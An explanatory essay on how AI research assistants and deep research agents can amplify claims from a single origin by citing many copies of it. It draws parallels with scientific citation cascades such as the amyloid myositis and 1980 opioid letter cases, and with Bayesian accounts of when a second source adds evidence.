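# Single-source dependence and claim amplification by AI research assistants

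## How AI research assistants find and use sources

An AI research assistant uses a language model to find documents and write a cited answer. The simplest kind is built into a search engine and answers a question in a few paragraphs with links. A deep research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps before it writes a long report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer deep research agents.

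Many people use these systems. In June 2026, Google put the number of monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, above 2.5 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 637 scientists they surveyed use some form of AI every day. The respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. "Some form of AI" also includes coding tools and specialised models as well as research assistants. Usage records give slightly more direct evidence of how scientists use AI for research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) classified over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a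 ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

A reader who sees five links behind a sentence may well take them as five reasons to believe it, an inference that has long caused trouble in science. In a citation cascade, researchers cite one another's work for a claim until it looks established, with little or no new evidence behind it. The neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped one in 2009 around a claim about a muscle disease. Such cascades build over years as people choose which papers to cite and repeat findings without the original doubts. An AI research assistant also chooses sources and repeats their claims, but it does so in minutes and for a great many readers, and it may reproduce parts of this process.

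### Five pages and one press release

In a fictional example, a company announces that its sensor insoles cut falls among older people by 30 percent. Its press release describes a trial with 48 residents of one care home and no comparison group. A newswire posts the release. A regional newspaper rewrites it, a trade magazine shortens it, a health blog cites the newspaper, and a buying guide mentions that several outlets report good results.

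Five pages claim that the insoles cut falls by 30 percent, and all five take the claim from the company's trial. A source is any document that an answer or paper cites. An origin is the observation, dataset or first statement from which a source takes its claim. An assistant that cites all five pages therefore has five sources but only one origin. Amplification is growth in a claim's apparent support through restatements that add no evidence. Here, the apparent support has grown from one source to five.

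An answer shows single-source dependence when it makes a claim that it would not have made if one source, or one origin, had been absent. The words "or one origin" matter. Delete the newspaper article and the assistant still finds four pages and still makes the claim, and the same goes for any other page on the list. Delete the trial, along with everything that anyone wrote about it, and the claim disappears. A test that removes pages one at a time would pass this answer as robust. (The claim may still be true. The insoles may work. What the answer gets wrong is how much anyone knows about them.)

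*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns much the same idea into a grading rule. The grader must trace each cited source to its "evidence root" and group the sources by root. Reprints of one press release share a root, as do repeated queries to one dataset, and a page that only summarises what other outlets report has no root of its own. The buying guide would therefore not add to the number of roots. But the grader relies on signs in the text, such as identical figures, matching wording or a named upstream source, so it would struggle to detect a shared root if a blogger changed 30 percent to "nearly a third" and left out the company's name.

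### From question to answer

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides a deep research agent's work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Agents repeat the middle stages many times. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), designs increasingly converge on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The question "Do sensor insoles prevent falls in older people?" can illustrate the process.

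**Query writing.** The system may rewrite the question into several search queries, or it may not search at all. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visit for 15.6 percent of these answers, though the logs may be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), whose author works for a vendor in this market, examined 80 real ChatGPT prompts and found search queries for only 20 of them, about two queries each. Searches occurred for 18 of 23 commercial prompts and 2 of 55 informational ones. Other samples show far higher search rates, so how often a system searches depends heavily on the product and on what people ask.

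A deep research agent bases each new query on its plan, its current sub-goal and the evidence it has collected so far. This lets the agent follow a lead, but it can also narrow the search. If the first page about insoles is based on the press release, the next query may include the company's name and its 30 percent figure. That query will return the other four pages before it returns a trial of a rival product.

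**Retrieval** fetches candidate documents for the model to read and limits every later step. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven deep research agents found with the papers that experts had cited on the same topics. The best agent found 21 percent of the expert-cited papers, and the best of three newer agents found 25 percent in a re-test. Results were better on a narrower task in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), where seven agents searched for the 19 primary papers behind one table of measurements on a heart-muscle protein. Over five runs, the best agent, Opus 4.8, found an average of 54 percent of these papers.

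A low share means that a study contradicting a press release may never reach the model. It does not prove that an agent relies on one origin, since two experts would also pick somewhat different papers. Access could further skew the sources toward press releases, which are free to read. In the heart-protein task, 37 percent of the real papers the agents cited were closed or paywalled, and for those an agent may have had little more than an abstract.

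**Ranking.** A formula then ranks the candidates. BM25, a standard one, scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the page's length. Tannenbaum uses it to measure how well a page fits a prompt. Two pages with nearly the same text get nearly the same score, so copies tend to appear together in the results. Search engines commonly merge exact duplicates into one result, but they can miss a rewritten story. If all five insole pages are in the top ten, half of the results the agent can see on the subject have the same origin.

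The agent also cannot easily look beyond the list of search results. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, includes instructions under which the agent may open only addresses that an earlier search returned. Under the same instructions, the agent should favour "multiple distinct URLs from different sources" to diversify its evidence. Five versions of the press release on five websites would satisfy that instruction, even though they share one origin.

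*OpenResearcher* (2026), an open pipeline for producing examples of deep research, gives the model three tools: "search" returns short excerpts, "open" fetches a full page, and "find" locates an exact phrase on that page. Many agents mostly stop at the excerpts. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) recorded what OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 did on 65 research questions. The excerpts it received had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words. It opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19 percent), and in 45 of the 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited.

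Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of the pages it cited on the same questions. That figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much of it the model received. QUEST, an open-source agent, visited 74 percent, but a second model read each page and passed back only an extract chosen to suit a stated goal. In the insole example, the 30 percent figure probably appears in the first hundred words of every page. Any mention of the 48 residents or the missing comparison group comes further down.

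**Selection and synthesis.** The model then selects passages and merges them into prose. Five excerpts that make the same claim can look like independent confirmation even if they are all versions of one text, because the excerpts may not show their shared origin. Singha Roy and colleagues faced this problem in their own grading and gave their automated judge an explicit rule: "Restatements of the same finding are one data point, not several." They did not include such a rule in their prompt for the agents that wrote the reports, which told them to support every factual claim with a source and to prefer recent, authoritative sources. Outsiders mostly cannot see the instructions used in commercial products, and some of those may say more about the origins of claims.

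**Citation.** Finally, the system attaches links to sentences. The format in *DEEPRUBRIC* lets the agent cite several numbered excerpts for one claim. This is useful when the excerpts report different studies, but it also lets the agent cite all five insole pages for a single sentence.

### Retrieved, cited and used

The pages a system retrieves, the pages it cites and the pages that shape its text are three overlapping sets, and none is a reliable proxy for another.

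AI research assistants usually retrieve more pages than they cite. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages per answer and cited a median of five. Assistants can also cite pages that are missing from their search logs. This was true of 7 percent of the citations by OpenAI's GPT-4o search models, either because OpenAI had trimmed the logs or because the model supplied the address from memory. An outside auditor who has only the list of links therefore cannot tell what else the system retrieved, or whether it left out a contrary study.

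A citation is also a poor guide to how much a page influenced an answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analysed answers to 602 prompts. Perplexity cited an average of 16.4 pages per prompt, Google 12.1 and ChatGPT 6.9. They then scored each cited page they could fetch for its apparent influence on the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's pages averaged 0.27, while Perplexity's and Google's each averaged 0.06. Part of that gap may arise because an answer that cites more pages has less room for each. Still, the results are consistent with ChatGPT drawing heavily on a few pages and Perplexity citing many that contribute little.

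Their score is a weighted sum:

- 0.20 for how often the answer refers to the page, up to three times
- 0.15 for how early the first reference comes
- 0.20 for the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers
- 0.25 for similarity of vocabulary between page and answer
- 0.20 for shared sequences of two and three words

Two parts of the score, which together make up 0.45 of the total, measure text similarity, so they cannot distinguish a page the model used from a copy it did not use. If the assistant paraphrased the newswire's version of the press release, a near-identical version in the trade magazine would score almost as well on those two parts. The authors call the score a proxy and do not claim that it shows causation. Testing whether a page changed an answer requires removing or adding the page and running the system again.

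Some of the text in an answer may not come from any retrieved page. In one of Tannenbaum's datasets, ChatGPT answered 16 prompts ten times each with web search available, and for four of them it gave no citation in any run. Established brands could still appear in answers that did not link to their own sites. The model may have learned about them in training or retrieved pages that it did not cite, but the data don't show which. Copies of a widely reprinted press release can reach an answer through the training data as well as through search results.

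### Invented and unsupported references

Inventing references, by citing links or papers that do not exist, is a better-known fault that is easy to confuse with dependence on one origin. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the rate of invented web addresses at 10.7 percent for two deep research agents and 4.8 percent for eight models with ordinary search. The agents also cited far more addresses per query, 113 for Google's and 41 for OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 for the search models. Newer systems can do much better, at least on a narrow task. In the search for heart-protein papers, five of the seven agents invented no references. One of the five, Opus 4.8, still missed nearly half of the papers the experts had used.

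The other fault is a citation that does not support its sentence. The page exists and covers the right topic, but it does not contain the claim the answer cites it for. A checker can find both faults by following each link and comparing the sentence with the cited page.

The answer about insoles passes that check. All five links open, and all five pages support the claim that the insoles work. A careful reader who followed the links would probably become more confident in the claim, unless one of the pages named the press release and the reader looked for the trial.

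## How unsupported claims became accepted in science

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a disease that slowly weakens the muscles, mostly in older people. Many specialists came to regard it as likely or even established that beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles repeated the claim. Greenberg (2009) traced where it got its support in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

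Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature, and found 242 papers that addressed the claim. He copied out every relevant statement and followed the 675 citations attached to them. He also recorded which papers contained experimental data on the claim, and whether each citation supported it, criticised it or did neither. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with data. Greenberg did no experiments, so his study examines the support for the claim and does not determine whether it is true.

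An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages identified the ten most authoritative papers in the network. All ten endorsed the claim, but only four contained data from patients' muscle. Those four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None of the four reported how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not clearly distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it is cut from.

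Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands. Two more papers came from the same laboratory as the four authoritative ones. They reported that the precursor protein also appears in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease examined, so its presence may be weak evidence about this one.

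### Four ways to distort a citation

Greenberg calls the neglect of these six papers citation bias, meaning that authors cite evidence for a claim far more often than comparable evidence against it. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers with patient data, 94 percent went to the four supportive papers, an average of about 50 each, while the six critical papers averaged about two each. Two of the neglected papers came from the favoured laboratory, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the gap. One of the two received no further citations from the laboratory's own members, although they made 104 citations to other data papers on beta amyloid.

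The bias also affected the disease models that other researchers built. Seventeen papers described animals or cells engineered to overproduce the precursor protein. These are good models only if patients overproduce the protein too. Of the 32 citations in these papers on that point, 31 went to the four supportive studies.

Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, usually reviews. He measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. A single review lay on 63 percent of the paths in the network, and four reviews by one research group accounted for 95 percent.

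These percentages are easy to misread because paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 54 paths, because each of the ten papers also connects to each experiment through the review. This is why supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007 while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Greenberg compared the leading review with randomly chosen papers, which carried about 2 percent of paths each, but almost any well-known review would carry more paths than a random paper. No review article mentioned the critical data, which is more telling, because a researcher who learned the subject from reviews would have had no reason to suspect that such data existed.

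Citation diversion means citing a paper but changing what it implies. One of the six critical papers found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Greenberg allows that "confirm" may be open to interpretation, though it at least exaggerates the finding. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

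In citation transmutation, papers come to cite a hypothesis as fact without any new data. An early paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim. Nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not address timing. Greenberg calls such citations dead ends.

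Greenberg also found these distortions in grant proposals. He obtained nine that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained citation bias or some form of invented fact. One proposal used the claim about timing to justify its focus on beta amyloid.

Greenberg then ran a simulation to see how much the bias mattered. Wherever a paper supported the claim, he added citations to comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones. The method partly guarantees this result, because the authority score depends on citations and the simulation adds them. Still, the simulation shows that the one-sided ranking came from what authors left out and would not have arisen from the data papers alone. Greenberg also infers that belief in the claim would have been balanced, but a simulation of citations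 cannot test that.

### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic drug. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter did not address people who take opioids at home for months to treat back pain.

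Many later authors cited a 1980 letter on opioid addiction as evidence for more than it showed. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged each one. Of the citing articles, 439 (72 percent) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Some authors went much further. CBS News quoted one who described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

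Leung and colleagues also looked at 11 other letters from nearby issues of the journal, which had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the opioid letter rose noticeably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. This suggests that the letter became famous more because people wanted its conclusion than because its evidence was strong.

The letter is an unusually clear case of dependence on a single source. Its data may have been sound for the patients it covered, but later authors applied them beyond those patients. Any author who read all five sentences of the letter could have noticed the change.

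It is harder to say how much harm the citations did. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care, and see it as one of the ways drug companies and others exerted influence. Industry documents are consistent with this view. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (2024) reports that companies used 15 scientific articles to support five claims about opioids, and that the 1980 letter was one of several they used to support the claim that addiction was rare.

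Another idea from the same period, "pseudoaddiction," spread with even less data. Researchers coined the term in 1989 for patients who seem addicted but supposedly need more pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 contributed to it or questioned it, all on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, and none tested it empirically.

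### Fifty-one studies with the same flaw

Surgeons sometimes remove colorectal tumours that have spread to the lungs, an operation called pulmonary metastasectomy. *Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer* (Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure, 2011) applied Greenberg's method to the literature on this operation. It covered 51 follow-up studies of patients who had the surgery and 293 other publications that those studies cited. The follow-up studies typically reported five-year survival of 30 to 50 percent and credited the operation, although there had been no controlled trial.

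Of the 51 studies in the network, only two cited Torkel Åberg, a surgeon who worked in Sweden and argued in 1980 and again in 1997 that the patients might have lived longer because of how doctors selected them. Fourteen cited a general lecture from 1944 in which Alfred Blalock, a famous American surgeon, mentioned the removal of a lung. The tumour happened to be a metastasis, and Blalock did not report what became of the patient's cancer. Some of the 14 studies cited the lecture as the beginning of the practice.

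Åberg's publications have "metastasectomy" in their titles, so a keyword search would have found them, but nothing in the title of Blalock's lecture indicates the subject. Authors probably found Blalock in one another's reference lists. An AI research assistant that searches by keyword might therefore do better here than a reader who follows references, if it also cites what it finds.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) explains why follow-up studies could mislead. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would live for five years without surgery. Doctors who watch how each cancer develops might choose 100 patients for surgery, including all 50 who would have survived without it. Five-year survival after surgery would then be 50 percent even if the operation did nothing.

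Unlike the amyloid claim, this one had many origins and a great deal of data behind it, from 51 studies covering 3,504 patients. But sources are independent only if their errors are unrelated, and all of these studies could err in the same direction for the same reason. Fiorentino and colleagues compare adding such studies to rolling a snowball, which grows but is still "just more snow". Another follow-up study would have added patients without addressing Åberg's objection.

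Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues (2020) eventually reported a trial of 93 randomised patients in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer*. Patients in the control group survived much better than doctors had assumed. The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the operation, but it undercuts the belief that almost nobody survives without it. That belief had made the follow-up studies look so persuasive. Treasure, who had challenged the operation in print as early as 2007, helped to write the network analysis, the 2014 review and the trial report. All three therefore share a critic's perspective, though this affects a randomised comparison much less than it affects the choice of which citations to highlight.

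### How a sensible crowd can go wrong

Economists have shown that a crowd can settle on a wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Adopting is equally likely to be a good or a bad choice. Each person receives a private signal about which it is, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

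Suppose that each signal is right 70 percent of the time. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows it. The second person can work out the first person's signal from that choice. If the two signals agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and in this version of the model the second person follows their own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals, and there are three possibilities:

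- both people choose correctly, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both choose wrongly, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- they choose differently, with probability 0.42

If the first two people make the same choice, the third has two signals from them and one of their own. Even if the third signal points the other way, it cancels only one of the earlier two, and the shared choice still has a 70 percent chance of being right. The third person should therefore make the same choice regardless of their own signal. Because that choice reveals nothing about the third signal, the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that, a pattern called an information cascade.

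If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the third person. Each pair has a 0.58 chance of starting a cascade and a 0.09 chance of starting a wrong one, so about 16 percent of cascades (0.09/0.58) are wrong. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is about 1 percent.

How often cascades go wrong depends partly on what people do at a tie. In the original paper, people toss a coin, which makes the second person's choice less informative, and about 25 percent of cascades go wrong. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so this crowd is only slightly better than one person alone. If people could see one another's signals, a simple majority of 11 signals would be wrong about 8 percent of the time. In a cascade, a thousand people may agree because of two signals, and the last 998 choices add no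 evidence.

Greenberg suggests that the amyloid belief may have been an information cascade, but the model fits his case only loosely because it assumes that nobody can see the contrary signals. The contrary data on the muscle disease were in six published papers. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people who can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices eventually settle on the right answer.

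Cascades in the model are also fragile. If a cascade started from two matching signals, one opposing public result of similar quality cancels one of them. The next person whose private signal also goes against the crowd then faces a tie and can break away. Yet over roughly the next 12 years nobody rebutted the six critical papers, and most authors left them out, though the model implies that those papers should have reopened the question.

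One explanation is that public data can be hidden in practice. If researchers read only the reviews, and the reviews leave out six papers, those papers have about as much influence as private signals. This brings the case closer to the model, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the laboratory that produced two of the six papers, because its members obviously knew about those two.

Incentives may also help unsupported claims gain acceptance. Greenberg points out that joining a prevailing view can help researchers publish and win grants, while a negative result leaves them little to write about afterwards. Forgetting may contribute too. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019), Bishop describes citing three twin studies in talks on children's language disorders while leaving out a fourth with very different results. She knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with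 its authors, but noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If contrary evidence is private, people need to disclose it. If it is public but neglected, someone has to look for it beyond the standard reviews.

### How common are such cases?

These examples cannot show how often science accepts unsupported claims, because nobody chose them at random. Leung and colleagues examined the opioid letter after a public health disaster, Treasure already doubted the lung operation, and Greenberg says he chose the amyloid claim for its importance to patients.

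There is also no matching set of citation networks for claims that turned out to be true. Those networks might look much the same, with most citation paths running through reviews and researchers tending to ignore the occasional negative result. Greenberg says that many cascades of repeated claims are based on sound data. A lopsided network is therefore a reason to check the underlying data, but it does not by itself show that a claim is false.

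*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga et al., 2025), a much larger study, examined two familiar figures that are uncertain rather than plainly wrong. The figures are that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and uses 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. The study covered 3,693 documents that contained one of the figures or were cited for them. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for the figures provided original data. The paper also reports that 60 to 80 percent of citation paths ended in documents that had no supporting data or did not contain the number at all. However, its formula counts the documents that lead to such an endpoint rather than the paths, so a document that also leads to real data can still count as unsupported.

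They then recalculated both figures from available data and models. The share of grain grown under irrigation could be anywhere from 18 to 50 percent, and irrigation's share of water withdrawals anywhere from 45 to 90 percent. Both familiar numbers fall inside these ranges, so neither is clearly wrong, but the citations didn't show how uncertain they are. About 9 percent of citation paths turned a hedged figure into a firm one, and about 8 percent did the reverse.

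Researchers have measured citation bias, as distinct from full cascades, on many more topics. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) summarises a 2017 review by Duyx and colleagues of 52 studies designed to detect it. On average, articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without, and articles whose conclusions supported their authors' hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as other articles. Research quality was not related to the number of citations. The amyloid case was extreme by comparison, since the average supportive paper in Greenberg's network received more than 20 times as many citations as the average critical one.

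Citation bias varies a good deal between topics. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (2019) puts the citation advantage of positive studies at about 1.5 times and describes the bias as possibly limited. For one clot-dissolving drug for stroke, *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* (2016) found that positive trials received more than three times as many citations as neutral trials and nearly ten times as many as negative ones, though the analysis included only eight trials of that drug. The bias can also run the other way. Gøtzsche describes a study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. The unsupportive trials were mostly newer, so the review authors may simply have preferred recent work.

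When choosing what to cite, authors may also respond more to a paper's stated conclusions than to its findings. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (2017) examined citations in research on possible links between swimming pools and childhood asthma. A paper's stated conclusion seemed to affect how often others cited it, while the conclusion its data supported did not. This matters for anyone who relies on abstracts, where authors often state their conclusions.

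Some citation errors appear to be copied from earlier papers. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, used a language model to compare 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching findings in the papers they cited. On a scale from 1 (a different claim) to 5 (an identical claim), most scores were around 3.5. They also found a "telephone effect". When a paper cites both an original paper and a later paper that describes it, its account of the original tends to be less accurate if the later paper's account was inaccurate. Liu, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, mention a study of much-cited biomedical papers in which about a fifth of inaccurate citations were connected to earlier chains of inaccurate citation. By that estimate, most citation errors are not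 inherited.

A moderate bias towards positive results is common, at least in biomedicine, where most of the studies were done. Nobody knows how often it grows into a cascade like the amyloid one. A 1.6-fold bias could compound if each generation of authors chose its references from the previous generation's lists, but that figure is an average across articles, so it does not show whether this happened for any particular claim.

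### Citing without believing

Authors may cite a paper because they believe its claim, but they may also cite it to criticise it, acknowledge earlier work or please a reviewer. A raw citation count is therefore weak evidence of what researchers in a field believe. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* (2014), a study of citation bias in research on job strain and heart disease, lists critical citations among its limitations.

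Greenberg and Leung avoided the simplest form of this problem by reading the citing sentences. Greenberg classified 636 citations as supportive and 21 as critical, and Leung and colleagues counted only 439 of 608 citations as endorsing the claim that addiction was rare. Still, an author may write in support of a claim without having thought much about it. Puy and colleagues note that the irrigation figures usually appear in the first lines of a paper, where authors explain why their topic matters. Greenberg treats a claim's authority in the network as a measure of the community's belief in it, but he did not ask researchers what they believed.

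Some authors have not even read what they cite. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes several attempts to detect this through copied mistakes. Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Thirty-four of them, or 23 percent, repeated the book's mistake. Chen and colleagues report that Simkin and Roychowdhury used the spread of misprints in physics to estimate that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of references from other papers' lists. Someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another list, so a copied misquotation is stronger evidence than a copied misprint that an author did not read the source. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited a particular study and also quoted a passage that the study had quoted inaccurately. Six of the seven repeated every inaccuracy.

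Direct detection gives much smaller numbers. Liu and colleagues looked for authors who cite an original paper while drawing on an intermediary they do not name. In the literature on one class of cancer drugs, they flagged 0.3 percent of about two million pairs of records, and experts confirmed 85 of the 100 flagged cases they checked. This figure is not comparable with the estimate from physics because it is a share of pairs rather than of references, and the method flags only pairs with similar wording and at least ten shared references.

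If many citations are routine or copied, Greenberg's network is weaker evidence of what specialists sincerely believed, but the support for the claim is no stronger. A copied reference adds a citation without the judgement of someone who has read the experiments and found them convincing, and later readers usually cannot tell the difference. A citation can have consequences even if its author was not sincere. Reviewers of the grant proposals that Greenberg obtained saw a sentence and a reference, and the proposals received funding.

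## When a second source adds evidence

The less likely a second source was to repeat a false claim, the more its agreement should raise a reader's confidence. A newspaper that prints every press release will print true and false ones alike, so its story adds no evidence beyond the release. A laboratory that runs its own trial will usually fail to confirm a false claim, so its confirmation adds a lot.

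Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A certain kind of source makes the claim 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. Finding the claim in one such source multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. This raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31 percent.

Two sources are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, learning that one makes it does not change the probability that the other does. Each independent source multiplies the odds by its full factor. Three of them multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 9, or 88 percent. One source and two pure copies leave the reader at 31 percent, because the copies would contain the claim whether or not it was true. The reader could be 99 percent sure if the five insole pages drew on five separate trials, but only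 31 percent sure if they all drew on one.

The definition has to include those two assumptions because reliable sources tend to agree even if they have no contact. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of copying. In the example, a second source has a 26 percent chance of making the claim before the reader has seen anything. Once the reader knows that the first source makes it, the chance rises to 38 percent, only because the claim is now more likely to be true. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) gives the example of two students who each answer five questions in six correctly. They must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they never meet.

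### Partly dependent sources

Many sources are neither independent nor pure copies. Two newspapers may interview different patients but rely on the same company spokesman. For sources that estimate a number, such as the share of falls that an insole prevents, a simple formula gives the discount. If *n* sources have errors of similar size, and any two of those errors have correlation *r*, the group is worth

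*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation makes this larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent sources that would be equally precise.

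If the correlation *r* is 0.5, ten sources count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 2, because the limit is 1/*r*. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler and work out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports. In their model, each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when the correlation between them is 0.3, and 1.27 when it is 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overstates the evidence in this setting but is roughly right.

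It is hard to know *r*, since nobody publishes it for web pages. Someone who assumes it is 0.2 when it is actually 0.6 will count ten sources as 3.6 independent ones instead of 1.6.

### A leader and his followers

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which a novice must choose between experts who disagree. It may seem natural to count how many other experts are on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The argument has four steps:

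1. A novice who learns that someone believes a claim should multiply the odds by a ratio: how likely the belief is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false.
2. If a leader and a follower both believe the claim, the novice should multiply by the leader's ratio and then by the follower's, and the follower's ratio must take the leader's belief as given.
3. Given the leader's belief, a blind follower is certain to share it, whether the claim is true or false.
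4. The follower's ratio is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. A thousand more followers would not change them either.

A follower's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Someone who adopts 40 percent of the leader's beliefs, but is no more likely to adopt the true ones, has a ratio of 1, just as a blind follower does. Similarly, a newspaper that is short of space can reject most press releases and still add no evidence if it chooses which ones to print for their entertainment value.

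Suppose a newspaper phones an outside expert before printing a release, and as a result prints 90 percent of true releases and 45 percent of false ones. That ratio of 2 means its story raises the reader's confidence from 31 to 47 percent. If the newspaper rejected the release, confidence should fall from 31 to about 7 percent. But a search engine cannot return a story nobody printed, so an AI research assistant would see only the newspapers that accepted the release.

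Critics have mostly questioned whether real followers are like the ones in step 3. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind the argument is not true in general, and that the formal version depends on an illegitimate assumption. One objection is that followers usually choose their leader, and may choose well. Jennifer Lackey developed it in 2013, and Barnett explains it with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning first, his agreement clearly adds evidence for her answer. Even if he only considered whether Beth was generally good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is.

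Barnett replies that the useful evidence in the last case is Chad's opinion of Beth, which is separate from his answer. If Chad had judged Beth to be reliable but then missed the exam through illness, an observer who knew of his judgement would have just as much reason to trust her. Chad's copied answer adds evidence only if the observer doesn't already know that he trusts Beth, because the answer then reveals his judgement. On this account, one belief depends completely on a second if an observer could have predicted the first with certainty from the second.

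Both sides seem to me partly right. Suppose a reader thinks that three newspapers in ten phone an expert, as above, and that the other seven print everything. If the reader doesn't know which kind of newspaper ran a story, the story has a ratio of about 1.16 and raises the reader's confidence from 31 to 34 percent. Lackey is right that the story adds something, but it adds far less than an independent source, which would have raised the reader's confidence to 64 percent.

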